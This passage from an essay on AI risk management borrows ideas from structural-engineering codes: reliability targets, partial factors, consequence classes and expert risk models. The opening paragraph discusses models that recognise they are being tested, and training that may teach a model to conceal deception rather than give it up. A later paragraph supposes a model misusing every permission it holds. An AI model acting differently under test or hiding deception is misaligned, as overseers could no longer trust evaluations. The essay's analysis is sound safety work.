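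More realistic tests reduce the problem. In the simulated conversations, all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. But training may make the problem worse, as a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer argues in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as the engineer's personal view. Engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive less, or only to conceal deception better, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

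### A short record of a changing technology

The American committee of 1980 could calibrate to accepted practice because people had lived with steel and concrete buildings for generations. The OpenAI study, by contrast, covers four successive models in about eight months. Zhao therefore wants every reliability claim to state the version it applies to, a review date and the changes that would require a new assessment, including changes in who uses the system and for what.

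Even a short record helps for common failures. The previous model's failure rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as the simulation did, so a regulator could reasonably require each new model to be no worse than its predecessor. The comparison should be with a fixed baseline, though, because if every release were allowed to be 20% worse than the one before, the failure rate after ten releases would be about six times the original.

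Precedent can't justify a limit for catastrophes in this way. As with rare earthquakes, a few years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, and each new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. Users have also had little chance to accept a risk that nobody has measured.

### From a risk target to limits that developers can check

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. It describes a possible arrangement for AI in which developers would model how their system could cause harm and estimate the probability and size of each harm. Independent experts would audit these risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

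In structural terms, this would require an explicit reliability calculation for every product. Building codes, which the review does not cover, spare designers this work because a committee does it once for everyone. For AI, this would mean that a regulator sets the acceptable risk, experts translate it into limits on test results, and developers show that they meet those limits. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar use of risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The structural terms could carry over as follows:

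| Structural code | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Target reliability index | A limit on the annual probability of a specified harm from all copies of a model together |
| Characteristic load | The level of dangerous ability that only 5% of expert testing teams would manage to exceed |
| Characteristic strength | The share of attacks that safeguards stop in all but the worst 5% of trials |
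| Partial factor | A margin for what the tests miss |
| Consequence class | A category based on the number of users, what the system can access and the worst credible harm |

Suppose teams of testers attack a model's safeguards in 30 separate trials. On average 4% of the attacks get through, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the results follow a normal distribution, no more than 6.5% of attacks would get through in 95% of trials. This 6.5% is the characteristic value. Multiplying it by a partial factor of 1.5 gives a design value of 9.7%. The model passes if the committee's limit is 10%, and an outside engineer could check every step of the calculation.

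The committee would still need a reason to choose 1.5. In structural codes, a factor depends partly on how far formulas differ from reality, and the errors in OpenAI's forecasts are comparable data. Suppose the errors are lognormally distributed and nine out of ten forecasts are within a factor of five of the true rate. For a β of 3.8 and CEN's usual sensitivity factor for loads, the design value method gives a partial factor of about 13. If the forecast error is by far the largest uncertainty, the sensitivity factor rises to 1.0 and the partial factor to about 41.

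Even these factors may be too low. Under the same assumptions, an underestimate by a factor of 21 should occur about once in 1,000 forecasts, but Williams and colleagues found one among 20 forecasts for a single model. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Engineers can fix these differences, so better simulation could lower the factor, as quality control does for masonry.

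Consequence classes would be easier to adopt. Without estimating any probabilities, a committee could put a billing assistant that can't change accounts in a lower class than a system that controls a power grid. Setting targets for the most severe failures is harder. The JCSS table of targets only covers failures that would cost up to nine times as much as the structure. Beyond that, the JCSS calls for a full cost-benefit analysis. A model that cost $1 billion to develop and could contribute to $1 trillion of damage would be over that limit by a factor of more than 100.

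For such extreme harms, Touzet and colleagues do not want to rely on probabilities alone. All five fields combine them with fixed requirements. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs such guarantees against the most severe harms, but that developers cannot yet provide them. Developers do not assemble a model from parts that they can test separately, and nobody can list all the accidents it should withstand. The review therefore calls for research into provably safe AI systems.

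Structural codes also contain a more modest fixed requirement that AI developers might be able to use sooner. Designers remove a column from the calculation and check that the building would still stand, regardless of why the column might fail. Developers could assume that a model will misuse every permission it has, and check whether the surrounding software limits the damage. Engineers can test passwords, network barriers and spending limits individually, even though the model itself has no separate parts they can test. This check would do little against harms that need no special permissions, such as giving a user dangerous instructions.

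### Can experts supply the missing numbers?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together AI developers, researchers and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's summary of the discussion has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that advanced AI is new and constantly changing, that data on past incidents are limited, and that people use it for so many purposes that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

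The reply is fair about novelty. But a reactor has pumps, valves and pipes, and the first large study of reactor risk, published in the United States in 1975, combined failure probabilities for such components into a probability for the whole plant. Touzet and colleagues say analysts took those probabilities from historical data, component tests and expert judgement. AI analysts have little data and no separate components, so they have to rely much more on judgement.

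In one risk-modelling study that the review describes, researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve and asked how likely attackers would be to complete a particular step of an attack with that model's help. SaferAI, where most of the review's authors work, has built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks using a similar approach. Each combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.

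These models estimate harm. Touzet and colleagues point out that the capability scores developers publish are only inputs to such an estimate. A risk model also shows which step limits attackers most, and therefore where a defence would help most.

Critics object that expert guesses dominate the result. Suppose a risk is the product of five estimates, each possibly wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The product could be wrong by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent, or 243 if all the experts err in the same direction. The estimated quantities also affect one another. When attacks become more profitable, more people attempt them, and when losses grow, defenders spend more. A model that treats the quantities as independent misses both effects. Experts who agree on every narrow question may therefore still reject the total.

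Experts could instead estimate the total risk directly, allowing for such effects in their own way. Defenders of the detailed models reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a vague question leaves each expert imagining a different attack. Both points are reasonable. Using both methods would show where their results differ, though neither can establish that the total is right. Structural committees also relied on expert judgement, but they could correct it with laboratory tests and decades of weather records. The cyberattack models still need to be compared with real incidents.

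Touzet and colleagues nevertheless want developers to make such estimates, with explicit uncertainty ranges, and to update them as evidence arrives. The engineer is less hopeful, writing in the essay that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models, while AI companies "have benchmarks", and that traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people.

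To show the scale of the problem, the essay compares a limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton with a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the first atomic bomb test, Compton decided to leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. The surveyed researchers gave a median estimate of 5 to 10% for human extinction from AI, and the lower figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is loose, as the essay partly acknowledges, because the survey figure covers a whole field over an unspecified period and records opinions, while Compton's colleagues could calculate their answer from known physics.

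The essay concludes that nobody should build such systems until people know how to do so safely. That conclusion depends on believing that the danger is very large, but the essay's complaint about disclosure does not. Companies in mature industries tell decision-makers how much risk remains after all precautions, and the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published such an estimate. A published figure might be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but outsiders could examine the assumptions behind it, as they have been able to do with β since the 1970s.
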